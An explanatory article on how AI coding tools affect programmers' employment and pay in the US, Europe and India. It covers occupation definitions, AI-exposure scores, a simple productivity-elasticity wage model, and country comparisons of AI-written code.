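# AI coding tools and programmers' pay in the United States, Europe and offshore markets

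## Programmers, AI coding tools and the ways their labour market is measured

Programmers, also called software engineers, developers or coders, write, test and repair software. They work for software companies, banks, governments and contracting firms, or for themselves. Since 2021 a growing share of their code has come from AI coding tools, which use large language models (the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) to write, complete, explain or test code. Because these tools do part of a programmer's work, they might lower programmers' pay, raise it, or leave it unchanged but affect how many programmers employers hire. It is hard to tell which of these has happened, partly because official statistics use different definitions of a programmer.

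### Who counts as a programmer

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), the main federal source on jobs and pay, divides programming work among several occupations, the most important being "computer programmers" and "software developers". Developers design applications. Programmers turn those designs into code, test it and fix the errors, according to BLS's *Computer Programmers*, though the duties overlap in some businesses. In everyday speech, "programmer" covers both groups and anyone else whose job is largely writing software.

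The distinction between programmers and software developers matters because the two groups have fared differently. In 2000 they were about the same size, with 689,000 computer programmers and 707,000 software developers employed full time, according to FRED's *Employed full time* series for each occupation, which the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis republishes from BLS data. By 2025 the number of full-time programmers had fallen to 352,000. This drop is weak evidence that AI destroyed programming jobs, because nearly four-fifths of it had already happened by 2022, and ChatGPT came out only in November of that year. Some of the lost jobs probably changed title, since BLS expects developers to take over some of the more skilled programming tasks.

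The computer programmer category has shrunk, but estimates of its size differ between surveys of households and surveys of employers. In *AI and Coder Employment*, Crane and Soto (2026), two economists at the Federal Reserve Board, found about one computer programmer for every five developers in 2022. They used the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of households that is also the basis for BLS's *Unemployment levels and rates by detailed occupation, 2025 Annual Averages*. BLS's *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) uses a survey of employers, in which firms classify their own workers, and its ratio is closer to one to eighteen.

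| Measure | Source | Computer programmers | Software developers | Programmers per 100 developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time employees, 2000 (households) | FRED | 689,000 | 707,000 | 97 |
| Share of US employment, 2022 (households) | Crane and Soto | 0.29% | 1.37% | 21 |
| Labour force, 2025 (households) | BLS | 389,000 | 2,330,000 | 17 |
| Employees, May 2025 (employers) | BLS | 92,230 | 1,687,890 | 5 |

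Two surveys from the same agency differ by a factor of four on how many computer programmers the United States has. The employer survey omits the self-employed, but that cannot explain a gap that wide. More likely, employers give a different job title to many people who call themselves programmers. The job title also matters for pay figures. In the employer survey, annual pay in May 2025 averaged $148,100 for developers and $105,170 for computer programmers.

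Crane and Soto define "coders" by skill instead of job title. O\*NET, a Department of Labor database that describes the content of each occupation, rates the importance of computer programming on a scale from 1 to 5, and they count everyone in an occupation rated above 2.76 as a coder. The cutoff is a judgement call, chosen to exclude computer and information systems managers, who are rated 2.75. The resulting group includes web developers and database administrators, but also some physicists and the operators of computer-controlled machine tools. O\*NET does not rate software developers, and its list of their tasks suggests that they mostly meet clients and draw up designs. Crane and Soto made an exception and included them, based on developers' own reports of their daily work.

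The resulting group makes up about 3.7% of US employment, or some 5.7 million jobs. Its growth has slowed since late 2022. But when Crane and Soto made the group a quarter larger or smaller, about half of their estimates of the slowdown were no longer statistically significant, though nearly all still showed slower growth.

The industry that BLS calls computer systems design employs more coders than any other. It consists largely of contractors who build and run software for other firms. Crane and Soto put its share of all coders at 33% in their breakdown by industry and at about 40% in their text. Official statistics classify this industry outside the "information" sector, the usual stand-in for "tech", so figures for information-sector jobs exclude the largest group of American coders.

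### From code completion to coding agents

GitHub Copilot, the first widely used AI coding tool, appeared in 2021, and Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub began selling it to large companies in January 2023. Raymond and Dillon (2026) describe its two main features in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*. Completion works inside the developer's code editor and suggests the next line, a whole function or a test, based on the surrounding code and comments. Chat lets the developer ask in ordinary English what a piece of code does or why it fails. With both features, the developer decides at each step whether to accept what the tool offers.

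A coding agent does a whole task. The programmer describes a result, such as a bug fixed or a feature added, and the agent finds and changes the relevant files, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again, then returns the work for review. Companies got these tools late. Raymond and Dillon date the enterprise version of Anthropic's Claude Code to August 2025 and that of Cursor, a rival tool, to October 2025. Until mid-2025, Copilot had little competition among corporate customers.

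AI coding tools have improved quickly. As of December 2026, coding agents often complete software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. They can work alone or in large teams that divide up a project. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies.

The move from completion tools to agents is a large change for the labour market. Completion saves a programmer typing and searching, while an agent can do well-specified jobs that a team leader might otherwise have given to a new recruit. Most of the careful evidence on employment concerns the earlier tools. Raymond and Dillon's data, for example, end in June 2025.

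### Scoring how exposed a job is to AI

To compare programmers with other workers, economists measure how much these tools matter in each occupation. They call this measure AI exposure and score it in two ways.

One approach is to judge what AI could do. O\*NET lists 18,796 pairs of occupation and task across 923 occupations. For each task, a human expert or a language model decides whether AI could cut the time it takes by at least half without loss of quality. The most influential ratings come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, 2023), which used both human raters and OpenAI's GPT-4. As *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) explains, a task scores 1 if a general chatbot is enough, ½ if the saving would need additional software built around it (or the ability to interpret images), and 0 otherwise. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi then average the task scores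 for each occupation, weighting each task by its share of working time.

If a chatbot alone can speed up 50% of a job's tasks, another 30% need extra software and AI cannot help with the remaining 20%, the job's exposure score is 0.5 + (0.3 × ½) = 0.65. This gives the middle group half weight. The score would be 0.5 with no weight on that group and 0.8 with full weight. No experiment can determine the right weight, because it depends on how far to count software that nobody has built yet. When Mouchel and colleagues re-rated every task with seven newer models, most of the difference from the 2023 ratings was in this middle group. Whether they counted more or fewer exposed workers than before depended on the weight they gave it.

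The other approach measures actual use of AI. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, matched conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, and requests that other software sends to it, to O\*NET tasks. Mouchel and colleagues explain that a task gets a positive score only if it appears at least 100 times in the work-related traffic and the 2023 ratings gave it ½ or more. These tasks score between ½ and 1, with higher scores where people tend to hand the task over entirely and lower scores where they work through it with Claude. eCommerceNews New Zealand reported that computer programmers rank first of all occupations on this measure, with about 75% of their tasks exposed.

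Measures of observed use have problems too. The second test depends on the judged ratings, so real use of AI for a task doesn't count if GPT-4 ruled that task out in 2023. The results also reflect who happens to use Claude. *Who Uses AI?* (2026) compared scores of this kind with what workers report in a survey and found no correlation above 0.41. The occupations over-represented among users also rank near the top in the judged ratings, so the errors do not cancel out. A low score may mean only that an industry is slow to buy AI tools. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) treats the two approaches as answers to different questions, one about what workers could be doing with AI and the other about what they are doing.

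Crane and Soto compared the 2023 judged ratings with Anthropic's first release of usage data, from February 2025, by marking off roughly the most exposed fifth of US employment under each. Occupations with 10% of all employment were in both groups, those with another 9.9% were only in the judged group, and those with 8.8% were only in the usage group. The two measures therefore overlap on only about half of the employment that each ranks as highly exposed. Programmers are the exception, with 99.5% of coder employment in the top group on the judged ratings and 98.2% on observed use. The high usage figure is unsurprising, since Crane and Soto chose to study coders partly because of the usage data, so the judged figure is a fairer check.

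In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, published in August 2026, BLS combined the two approaches. It ranked 831 occupations on three judged scores and two observed ones, then sorted them into four classes from "low" to "very high". The top class contains 206 occupations, including web developers, according to TechInformed. BLS warns that the classes do not forecast jobs or wages, and that the judged scores assume AI no better than it was in mid-2023, well before companies had coding agents.

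The choice of exposure score therefore makes little difference for programmers. But because nearly all of them are in the most exposed group, a comparison of exposed and unexposed occupations largely compares programmers with other workers. Anything else that hit software companies after 2022 will look like an effect of AI unless the researcher controls for it.

### What the figures on jobs and pay leave out

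The number of people employed is the most familiar measure and one of the slowest to change. Hires add to it, and separations (workers who quit or are dismissed) subtract from it. Suppose a firm with 1,000 programmers hires 30 and loses 30 each quarter. If it cuts hiring to 20 a quarter and still loses 30, its hiring has fallen by a third, but a year later it still employs 960 programmers. To see such changes, researchers need data on hires and separations. Raymond and Dillon get theirs from Revelio Labs, a private firm that tracks both by role and seniority.

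Job postings change even earlier, and sites such as Indeed can count them almost as they appear. But a posting only shows that a company intends to hire. The company may never fill the job, may hire several people from one posting, or may promote someone it already employs. Raymond and Dillon therefore also look at how long postings stay open. If there are fewer postings but each takes as long to fill as before, firms probably want fewer people. If postings stay open longer, firms may be failing to find people.

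Pay is harder to measure than jobs. Base pay is salary alone; total compensation adds bonuses and company shares, which can make up a large part of an engineer's income at a big technology company. The BLS employer survey measures something close to base pay. According to BLS's *Technical Notes for May 2025 OEWS Estimates*, it includes commissions and bonuses tied to output but excludes other bonuses, overtime and benefits. WageDex, a website that republishes the figures, lists stock compensation as another exclusion. An employer could therefore halve its share awards without changing the survey's pay figures. The survey also leaves out freelancers because it covers only employees.

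The household survey asks about usual weekly earnings, and its published medians cover full-time employees. For the whole US workforce, WageDex gives a median of $50,980 a year from the employer survey and about $64,064 from the household survey, mainly because the household figure leaves out part-timers. Estimates for a single small occupation are also noisy. FRED's *Employed full time* series on earnings puts the median computer programmer at $1,889 a week in 2023, $1,836 in 2024 and $2,043 in 2025. The 11% rise in 2025, straight after a fall, may reflect which few programmers were in the sample more than a change in the market.

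None of these figures is adjusted for inflation, so they don't measure real pay. If a programmer's salary rises 3% while prices rise 4%, the figures show an increase even though real pay has fallen.

Average pay can change simply because the mix of people employed changes, which is called a composition effect. A team of three juniors on $90,000 and seven seniors on $150,000 has an average salary of $132,000. If two juniors leave and the firm does not replace them, the average rises 8% to $142,500, even though nobody has had a raise. If AI mainly reduces the hiring of beginners, average pay could climb while the market for programmers weakens. Crane and Soto see no break in coders' average wages in 2022, but they warn that a shift towards older and more experienced staff could be hiding one.

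Pay data also arrive with a delay. The household survey is monthly (it missed October 2025 during a federal shutdown), but FRED's pay series for computer programmers is annual, and the 2025 figure arrived in late January 2026. The employer survey is much larger, with a sample of about 1.1 million workplaces, and much slower, because BLS pools six rounds of answers to reach that size. The estimates it published in May 2026 combine rounds from November 2022 to May 2025, with an average date of about February 2024. BLS adjusts the older wages to the final date, but a sudden change in programmers' pay would probably still show up only gradually.

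As of December 2026, those are still the newest figures from the employer survey, and every round in them is dated before Claude Code's enterprise launch. The figures reflect what programmers earned when the usual AI tool at a large company completed their lines of code and answered their questions.

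## How a tool that speeds up coding can raise or lower a programmer's pay

An AI coding tool lets a programmer produce more software in a day. Each piece of software therefore takes less labour, which lowers demand for programmers. But software also gets cheaper, so customers order more of it, which raises demand for programmers. Pay rises or falls depending on which effect is larger, and a small model can quantify both.

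### Productivity, price and pay

Suppose that all programmers are alike and that their labour is the only cost of making software. The model needs three quantities:

- Productivity, *a*, is the amount of finished software one programmer makes in a year. If a tool doubles the amount of code but testing and review take as long as before, *a* rises by much less than double.
- The elasticity of demand for software, ε, is the percentage rise in software bought when its price falls by 1%.
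- The elasticity of labour supply, η, is the percentage rise in the number of people willing to work as programmers when pay rises by 1%.

If software firms compete, the price of software settles at its labour cost, which is pay divided by productivity (p = w/a). A programmer who earns $150,000 and makes ten programs a year costs $15,000 per program. If a tool raises output to twelve programs, the cost falls to $12,500 each.

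The rest is easier in logarithms, because small changes in a logarithm (written Δln) are close to percentage changes. The price changes by Δln w − Δln a, so the amount of software sold changes by ε(Δln a − Δln w). The number of programmers needed, L, is the amount sold divided by productivity, which gives the demand for labour:

Δln L = (ε − 1) · Δln a − ε · Δln w

The number of people willing to do the work changes by

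Δln L = η · Δln w

Pay settles where the two are equal:

Δln w = [(ε − 1)/(ε + η)] · Δln a

Higher productivity raises pay if demand is elastic (ε above 1), which makes the tool a complement to programmers, and lowers pay if demand is inelastic (ε below 1), which makes it a substitute. The supply elasticity η determines how much of the adjustment falls on pay and how much on jobs, but not whether pay rises or falls.

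If a tool makes programmers 20% more productive, Δln a is 0.182. With η = 1, pay then falls about 6% if ε is 0.5 and rises about 6% if ε is 2. The elasticities are invented for illustration, so these figures are not estimates of actual changes in pay.

| Assumptions | Pay | Jobs | Price of software | Software sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.5, η = 1 | −6% | −6% | −22% | +13% |
| ε = 1, η = 1 | 0 | 0 | −17% | +20% |
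| ε = 2, η = 1 | +6% | +6% | −11% | +28% |
| ε = 0.5, η = 6 | −1% | −8% | −18% | +10% |
| ε = 0.5, pay fixed | 0 | −9% | −17% | +10% |

The row with η = 6 is included because the supply of programmers may be very elastic over a decade or so. *Recruitment of Foreigners in the Market for Computer Scientists* (Bound, Braga and colleagues, 2015) describes how US employers responded to the internet boom of the 1990s by hiring new computer science graduates, people in other occupations, and people from abroad. Between 1990 and 2000, the number of graduates working as computer scientists or software developers rose by 161%, while their median real weekly pay rose by only 18%. If only demand had shifted, those figures would imply a supply elasticity of nearly 6. That is probably too high, since the United States also created the H-1B visa for skilled workers in 1990, and the number of science and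 engineering graduates in India more than doubled over the decade. Both would have brought in more programmers at any level of pay. In a slump, supply is probably less elastic, at least for a while, because experienced programmers have few other jobs open to them that pay as well.

The model also assumes that competition makes software firms pass the saving on to customers. If firms kept their prices the same and took the saving as profit, sales would not grow, and firms would need 17% fewer programmers however elastic demand was.

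### How elastic is the demand for software?

Nobody has measured ε for software well, but economic history suggests how it might behave. In *AI and Jobs*, Bessen (2018) applied the same model to three American industries, holding pay constant so that jobs change by (ε − 1) · Δln a. Bessen estimated that the elasticity of demand fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995 for cotton cloth, from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982 for steel, and from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007 for cars. During the 19th century, output per worker in cotton rose nearly thirtyfold, but consumption rose a hundredfold, so the mills needed more workers. Once demand became inelastic, further productivity gains reduced the number of jobs.

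Bessen's explanation is that buyers value some uses of a product much more than others. Suppose the possible uses of a piece of software are worth between $0 and $100, evenly spread, and customers buy it for every use worth more than its price. At $80, they buy it for 20% of the uses. A 10% price cut, to $72, raises that to 28%, so sales grow by 40%. At $20, they already buy it for 80% of the uses, and a 10% cut increases sales by only 2.5%. The elasticity has dropped from 4 to 0.25, although buyers' tastes haven't changed. A large enough price cut can therefore make elastic demand inelastic, so an estimate of ε from before AI coding tools could be a poor guide to what happens after them.

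Bessen (2026) argues in *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs* that software is still at the elastic stage. US software output, adjusted for price changes, has grown by about 9.3% a year. Output per developer grew by 3.9% a year from 2003 to 2022 and by 6.0% a year from 2022 to 2025 (three years of data, which Bessen calls only suggestive). Since output grew faster than output per developer, firms needed more developers.

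This shows that demand for software has grown quickly, but not that it is elastic. People may buy more software because it is cheaper, or because they want more of it at any price, as they did when they bought smartphones and moved their businesses online. If productivity gains cut the price by 4% a year, and all of the 9.3% growth in output was a response to price, ε is about 2.3. If demand would have grown by 6% a year anyway, the same price cut accounts for only the other 3.3 points, and ε is about 0.8. Both cases fit the past growth in jobs, but a sudden jump in productivity would raise programmers' pay if ε is 2.3 and lower it if ε is 0.8.

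Bound and colleagues had the same problem when they studied the labour market. Estimating a demand curve requires a change in supply that is unrelated to demand. Immigration changes the supply of programmers, but it probably depends on demand too, because US employers sponsor most of the foreign programmers who arrive and presumably sponsor more of them when business is good. Bound and colleagues found no credible way to estimate the elasticity, so they ran their model with values they thought plausible, from 1.3 to 4.0. Their elasticity measures how hiring responds to pay rather than how software sales respond to price, but the two are equal where labour is the only cost. With η = 1, a 20% productivity gain would raise pay by between 2% and 12% across their range. Because the range is assumed rather than estimated, it is not evidence that demand is elastic.

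Crane and Soto think demand is more likely to be elastic in the long run, because businesses need time to adapt and develop new products. Programmers' pay could therefore fall at first and recover later. According to *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026), the recovery might come about because cheaper development makes software worth building for purposes that could not justify the cost before. Whether that would increase demand more than proportionally is an open empirical question, according to the paper.

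Demand for software stops mattering to programmers' pay if software can be made without programmers. Bessen wrote in 2018 that AI might eventually replace people completely in many more occupations, and partly for that reason limited the analysis to the next 10 or 20 years. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, Bessen found only one, elevator operator, that had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation. In the others, machines took over at most part of the work. That record is reassuring about most jobs, but it ends long before coding agents appeared, and it is weaker evidence about programming, where software can already carry out whole tasks.

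Studies of individual firms cannot establish the value of ε either. A company that adopts a coding tool before its rivals can cut its price a little and take their customers, so demand for its product is far more elastic than demand across the market. It might hire more programmers even if their employment falls across the market as a whole. Raymond and Dillon warn that if adopting firms grow at their competitors' expense, the effect on jobs across the market could be worse than the effect inside those firms.

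### When employers do not cut pay

In the formula, pay can move freely, but in practice employers seldom cut the salaries of current staff, because contracts may forbid it and staff who take a cut tend to resent it or leave. Economists call pay "sticky" when it adjusts slowly, especially downwards.

If pay stays fixed in the earlier case, where ε is 0.5 and productivity rises by 20%, Δln w is zero and the demand equation gives Δln L = −0.5 × 0.182 = −0.091. Jobs fall by about 9%, against about 6% when pay can fall. When pay can fall, programmers leave because the work no longer pays well enough, whereas under fixed pay the 9% still want a programming job at the going rate and cannot get one.

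Beginners are likely to make up a large part of that 9%. If a firm that normally loses 3% of its programmers each quarter stops hiring, it can shrink by 9% in three quarters without dismissing anyone.

When pay is sticky, it usually falls later, and employers at first adjust more by employing fewer programmers. If employers freeze salaries while prices rise by 3% a year, real pay falls by nearly 6% in two years, about the same cut as in the flexible case. A technology company can cut total compensation faster by making smaller share awards. Firms have less room to cut pay where collective agreements set pay scales, as they do in parts of Europe.

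There is little evidence on how sticky programmers' pay is in particular. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed the payroll records of millions of US workers in all kinds of occupations up to June 2026. It found that employers have so far adjusted to AI by changing how many people they employ, mainly by hiring fewer young workers, and not by changing base pay. Sticky pay would produce this pattern, but so would a very elastic supply of labour, as the row with η = 6 shows, or cuts in share awards. The paper describes its findings as early indicators, not as estimates of what AI has caused.

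### One software market, two regions

Programmers in California, Poland and India earn very different salaries, but much of their work goes to the same customers. *The IT Boom and Other Unintended Consequences of Chasing the American Dream* (Khanna and Morales, 2024) examines how closely the American and Indian industries are connected. Indian students learned computer science in the hope of joining the growing US industry. Because the United States capped its visas, many stayed in India, where they helped build an IT sector that eventually exported more than the American one.

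If two regions sell the same software into one market, both face the same price. Turning p = w/a around, pay in each region is that price multiplied by local productivity:

Δln w = Δln p + Δln a

Suppose, again for illustration, that the price of software falls by 10 log points as AI coding tools spread (one log point is a change of 0.01 in the logarithm, or about 1%). Productivity rises by 12 log points in region A, where programmers use the tools heavily, and by 8 in region B. Pay then rises by 2 log points in A and falls by 2 in B. This example assumes that the regions are the same size and that ε is exactly 1, so average productivity rises by 10 log points, the price falls by 10 and average pay does not change. If demand were elastic enough, pay could rise in both regions.

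Programmers in region B earn less even though they also produce more than before. A region that avoided the tools would do worse, since its programmers' pay would fall by the full 10 points. A small region that adopted the tools early would do best. Its extra output would hardly affect the world price, so its programmers would keep nearly all of the gain.

In reality, software from different places is not interchangeable. A bank in Frankfurt may want programmers who speak German and know its regulator's rules, so their pay depends partly on the local market. Exchange rates also move, sometimes by more than the few percentage points discussed here. Still, the example shows why the same tool could push pay in opposite directions in two countries, and why a fall in pay somewhere does not prove that programmers there use AI a lot.

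### Which part of the job the tool takes over

This section has so far assumed that all programmers are the same and that a tool makes them all faster. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) argue that pay also depends on whether a machine takes over the hard or the easy part of a job. They treat an occupation as a bundle of tasks, some needing more expertise than others. Each worker must be able to do every task that machines have not taken over, so the hardest remaining task decides who can enter the occupation. If a machine takes over the most expert tasks, people with less training can do what is left. They move in, employment rises and pay falls. If it takes over the inexpert tasks, the people who remain spend their time on harder work that fewer others can do. Their pay rises, and employment falls relative to other occupations.

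Autor and Thompson's main example is a pair of clerical jobs that computers changed after 1980. Computers took over routine bookkeeping from accounting clerks, who kept solving problems and making decisions. Between 1980 and 2018, the number of these clerks in the United States fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, but their average real hourly pay rose from $13.07 to $18.17. Computers took over the more skilled work of stock and inventory clerks, such as checking records and computing prices, and left them the counting and stocking. Their number rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, and their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

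In the simple model, productivity moves pay and jobs in the same direction. For both groups of clerks they moved in opposite directions, which is what happens when the supply of qualified workers changes. Adding this to the model takes one extra term. If the tool changes the number of people able to do the job at a given level of pay by *s* (in logs), then

Δln w = [(ε − 1) · Δln a − s]/(ε + η)

In the earlier case, with ε = 2, η = 1 and a 20% productivity gain, pay rose by 6%. If the tool also lets 50% more people do the work, pay falls by 7% instead and jobs grow by 39%. If it raises the skill required so that 20% fewer people qualify, pay rises by 14% and jobs fall by 8%. Pay can therefore fall even when demand for software is elastic. Autor and Thompson assume elastic demand throughout, partly to show this result.

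Autor and Thompson tested the idea on 303 US occupations by comparing official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018. They scored the expertise each task requires by the rarity of the words in its description, on the theory that specialists use specialist vocabulary. In occupations that lost expert tasks, pay fell relative to other occupations and employment rose, while the reverse happened in those that lost inexpert tasks. This is good evidence for the economy as a whole. It is less secure for engineers, because the word test underrates technical tasks described in common words such as "analyze", "test" and "develop", as those of many science and engineering jobs are. Autor and Thompson also acknowledge that accounting clerks could have declined because demand for their work had run out, which would explain the lost jobs but not, by itself, the higher pay.

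A junior software engineer who left university last year knows a programming language and the standard algorithms, and spends most of the day turning other people's specifications into code. A senior engineer with fifteen years' experience also writes code, but earns more for knowing which design will survive a tenfold increase in users, or why the billing system fails at the end of every quarter. The junior engineer's knowledge is mostly codified, meaning that it is written down and others can learn it from books. Much of the senior engineer's knowledge is tacit, meaning that it comes from experience and most of it has never been written down.

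Language models learn from text, so they should be better at replacing codified knowledge. Davis, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, combines this point with Autor and Thompson's theory in *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*. Davis argues that work based on codified knowledge is the expert part of an entry-level job but the inexpert part of an experienced worker's job. A tool that writes routine code would then take away what makes a junior engineer valuable and give a senior engineer more time for highly paid work. Davis finds some support for this in the wage growth of 205 occupations.

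In Autor and Thompson's theory, once a machine does the expert part of a job, more people qualify for the rest and employment rises, at least at first. Davis instead expects entry-level workers to have trouble finding jobs. The two differ because the theory assumes that the remaining tasks stay together in the same job. For inventory clerks they did, because somebody still had to count the boxes. But a junior engineer's remaining tasks might be fixing a configuration file, updating a ticket and attending a meeting, and a senior engineer or a coding agent could take over all of them. The junior job would then disappear instead of becoming easier to get.

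The limited evidence available favours Davis. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of young workers fell in occupations built on codified knowledge, and that employment of experienced workers grew faster in those built on tacit knowledge. They call this suggestive. But workers in other occupations may start to write code with AI's help, as Crane and Soto point out, and the figures may not count them as programmers. For example, an accountant who builds a reporting tool with a coding agent is still counted as an accountant.

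Davis also points out that people acquire tacit knowledge in junior jobs. If firms stop offering those jobs, the supply of senior engineers will shrink some years later, which under the model would raise pay for those who remain.

### Telling the accounts apart in the data

Each of these accounts predicts a different combination of changes in jobs and pay. For the two cases that depend on expertise, the table follows lecture slides from MIT (2026), in which pay may stay flat when expert tasks are automated, and employment may stay flat when inexpert tasks are automated.

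| Account | Jobs | Pay | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic demand | Up | Up | Software sales grow faster than productivity |
| Inelastic demand, flexible pay | Down | Down | Programmers leave for other occupations |
| Inelastic demand, sticky pay | Down further | Flat, then falling behind inflation | Little hiring, many applicants, smaller share awards |
| Tool takes over expert tasks | Up | Flat or down | People with less training enter |
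| Tool takes over inexpert tasks | Flat or down | Up | Employers ask for more experience |
| Tool replaces codified knowledge and junior jobs dissolve | Down for juniors, steady or up for seniors | Up for seniors | Average age of programmers rises |
| One market, uneven productivity gains | Vary by region | Up where productivity rises by more than the price falls, down elsewhere | Software gets cheaper everywhere |

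Davis writes that if AI were simply automating jobs, both employment and wages should fall, but this is true only if pay is flexible. When jobs fall and average pay holds steady or rises, there are at least three possible explanations: pay is slow to adjust, the tool has taken over the tasks that need little expertise, or firms have stopped hiring juniors, which raises the average because fewer low-paid workers are included in it.

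Pay data on individuals could distinguish between these explanations. If pay is sticky, starting salaries should weaken first, because a new recruit has no existing salary to protect. If the tool has taken over inexpert tasks, an experienced engineer who stays in the same job should get a larger raise than similar workers elsewhere. If average pay rose only because the mix of workers changed, neither should happen. However, most published pay series do not follow individuals.

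## How much AI coding tools are used in different countries

If programmers in different countries sell software into the same market, the pay of those who get more out of AI coding tools should rise relative to the pay of those who get less. Testing this requires knowing how much programmers in each country use the tools, and the best evidence of that comes from the code they write.

### How much code AI writes

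In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise AI-written code and ran it on public projects on GitHub, the largest website for sharing software. They looked at functions written in the programming language Python. A function is a self-contained block of code that does one job.

The researchers trained the classifier on functions they knew were written by either a human or an AI. The human functions were mostly from 2018, before capable language models existed. To create AI versions, the researchers had one language model describe each human function in English, including its inputs and outputs, and a second model write a new function from that description alone. Because both versions do much the same job, the classifier has to tell them apart by how the code is written.

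On functions that were not in its training data, the classifier did well. Given one AI-written and one human-written function at random, it rates the AI-written one as more likely to be AI's work 96% of the time. It still makes mistakes in both directions, so the researchers correct the average. If the classifier flags a share *d* of all functions, catches a share *t* of the AI-written ones and wrongly flags a share *f* of the human ones, the true AI share is

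y = (d − f)/(t − f)

If a detector catches 90% of AI-written functions, wrongly flags 10% of human-written ones, and flags 33% of all functions, the AI share is (0.33 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10), or about 29%. Without this correction, AI would appear to have written 10% of the code in 2018.

The sample covers 2019 to 2024 and contains 5 million functions from 31 million commits (saved batches of changes to a project). It includes 100,097 American developers and a total of 60,000 from China, France, Germany, India and Russia, with 2,000 drawn per country for each year.

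By the end of 2024, AI was writing about 29% of new Python functions in the United States, 23–24% in Germany and France, and 20% in India. Complexity Science Hub's *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code*, a summary from the Vienna institute that led the research, also gives 15% for Russia, 12% for China, and about 5% for the United States in 2022. The American share therefore rose by somewhat less than one percentage point a month, which put Germany and France perhaps six to nine months behind. The American lead was shrinking, and India was catching up quickly.

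American developers who had just joined GitHub used AI for 37% of their code, compared with 27% for the most experienced.

These figures cover open-source Python code. People who publish such code can often choose their own tools, while a bank's programmers may need legal approval first. Daniotti and colleagues point out that their 29% estimate is close to what Microsoft and Amazon have claimed for their own code. This gives some support for applying the estimate to large American technology companies, but they offer no similar check for German or French firms. The Chinese figure is less certain than the others because many programmers there use a rival site, Gitee. The data also end before companies had coding agents.

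### Access and intensity since 2024

Most of the more recent figures measure how many people have used an AI tool at all, rather than the share of code that AI writes. Countries can rank quite differently on these two measures.

Microsoft uses data from its own products to estimate the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given quarter. The American figure was 31.3% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026). It rose to 33.0% in the second quarter, which ranked the United States 21st in the world, while France, Ireland and Norway were all close to 50%, according to 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). France is therefore well ahead of the United States in generative AI use, though it was behind in AI-written code at the end of 2024.

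Microsoft's figure counts a French teacher who asks a chatbot for one lesson plan in the quarter the same as a programmer who runs coding agents all day. According to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026), the measure covers only certain websites and apps and leaves out AI features built into other software. A programmer who uses AI only inside a code editor may therefore not be counted.

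Anthropic's usage index divides a country's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population, so a score of 1 means average use per working-age person (Anthropic, 2026). In February 2026, the United States ranked fifth, behind Singapore, Israel, Luxembourg and Switzerland, and Australia ranked seventh with a score of 4.1, according to Anthropic's report on Australia. By July, Australia ranked first with a score above 6, according to *Australia tops Claude usage per capita, Anthropic says* (Tarre, 2026).

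Wanyoike (2026) reports in *Where people use Claude AI the most* that the United States accounted for 21.6% of the world's Claude use in 2025, and Germany and France for between 2.1% and 2.6% each. The United States has about four times Germany's population and five times France's, so Americans used Claude roughly twice as much per head as Germans or the French.

Use per head can differ greatly from use per programmer. India scored only 0.28 on the index, 98th of 116 countries, according to Business Today's *India ranks low on Claude usage* (2026). The American score was at least fourteen times higher, yet AI's share of Python code was 29% in the United States and 20% in India. Most Indians don't work at a computer, and those who use Claude are unusually likely to be writing software. Computer and mathematical tasks, which are mostly coding, made up 45.2% of Indian use, against 34% worldwide,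 according to Outlook Business' *India Becomes Second-Largest Claude.ai Market*. India had 5.8% of all Claude use at the time, according to Anthropic's *India Country Brief* (2026), so it had nearly 8% of the coding use.

Chat data also miss a growing share of AI-assisted programming. Coding was still the most common use of Claude in early 2026, but The Decoder reported that it was moving from the chat website to Claude Code and other software that calls the model directly. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in June that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI. Its country rankings are based on the chat website, so they are a weaker measure of programmers' use than they were in 2025.

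| Measure | Type | United States | France | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions written by AI, end of 2024 | Intensity | 29% | 23–24% | 20% |
| Working-age people who used generative AI, second quarter of 2026 | Access | 33% | Nearly 50% | – |
| Share of world Claude use, 2025 | Total use | 21.6% | 2.1–2.6% | 7.2% |
| Claude use per head, February 2026 (average = 1) | Use per head | Above 4.1 | – | 0.28 |

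Surveys suggest that a large majority of developers now use AI tools. *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* (Giray, Demirörs and colleagues, 2025) found that 80% of its respondents used generative AI regularly. It also cites a survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, in which 84% of respondents used AI tools or planned to, and 51% of professionals used them daily. Neither result helps much with comparing countries. The study by Giray and colleagues had 204 respondents in 38 countries, an average of about five per country.

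The official business surveys, run by the Census Bureau in the United States and coordinated by Eurostat in the European Union, ask firms whether they use AI. These surveys are far larger, but they also measure access rather than how much firms use AI. A firm that uses AI to translate its emails counts as an adopter, just like one whose agents write most of its code.

### Why Europe trails

Johannes Wachs, one of the researchers, finds it unsurprising that the United States leads, because the leading language models come from there, according to the Complexity Science Hub. Governments or the AI companies blocked access in China and Russia. Neither did so in Germany and France, so the lag in those two countries needs another explanation.

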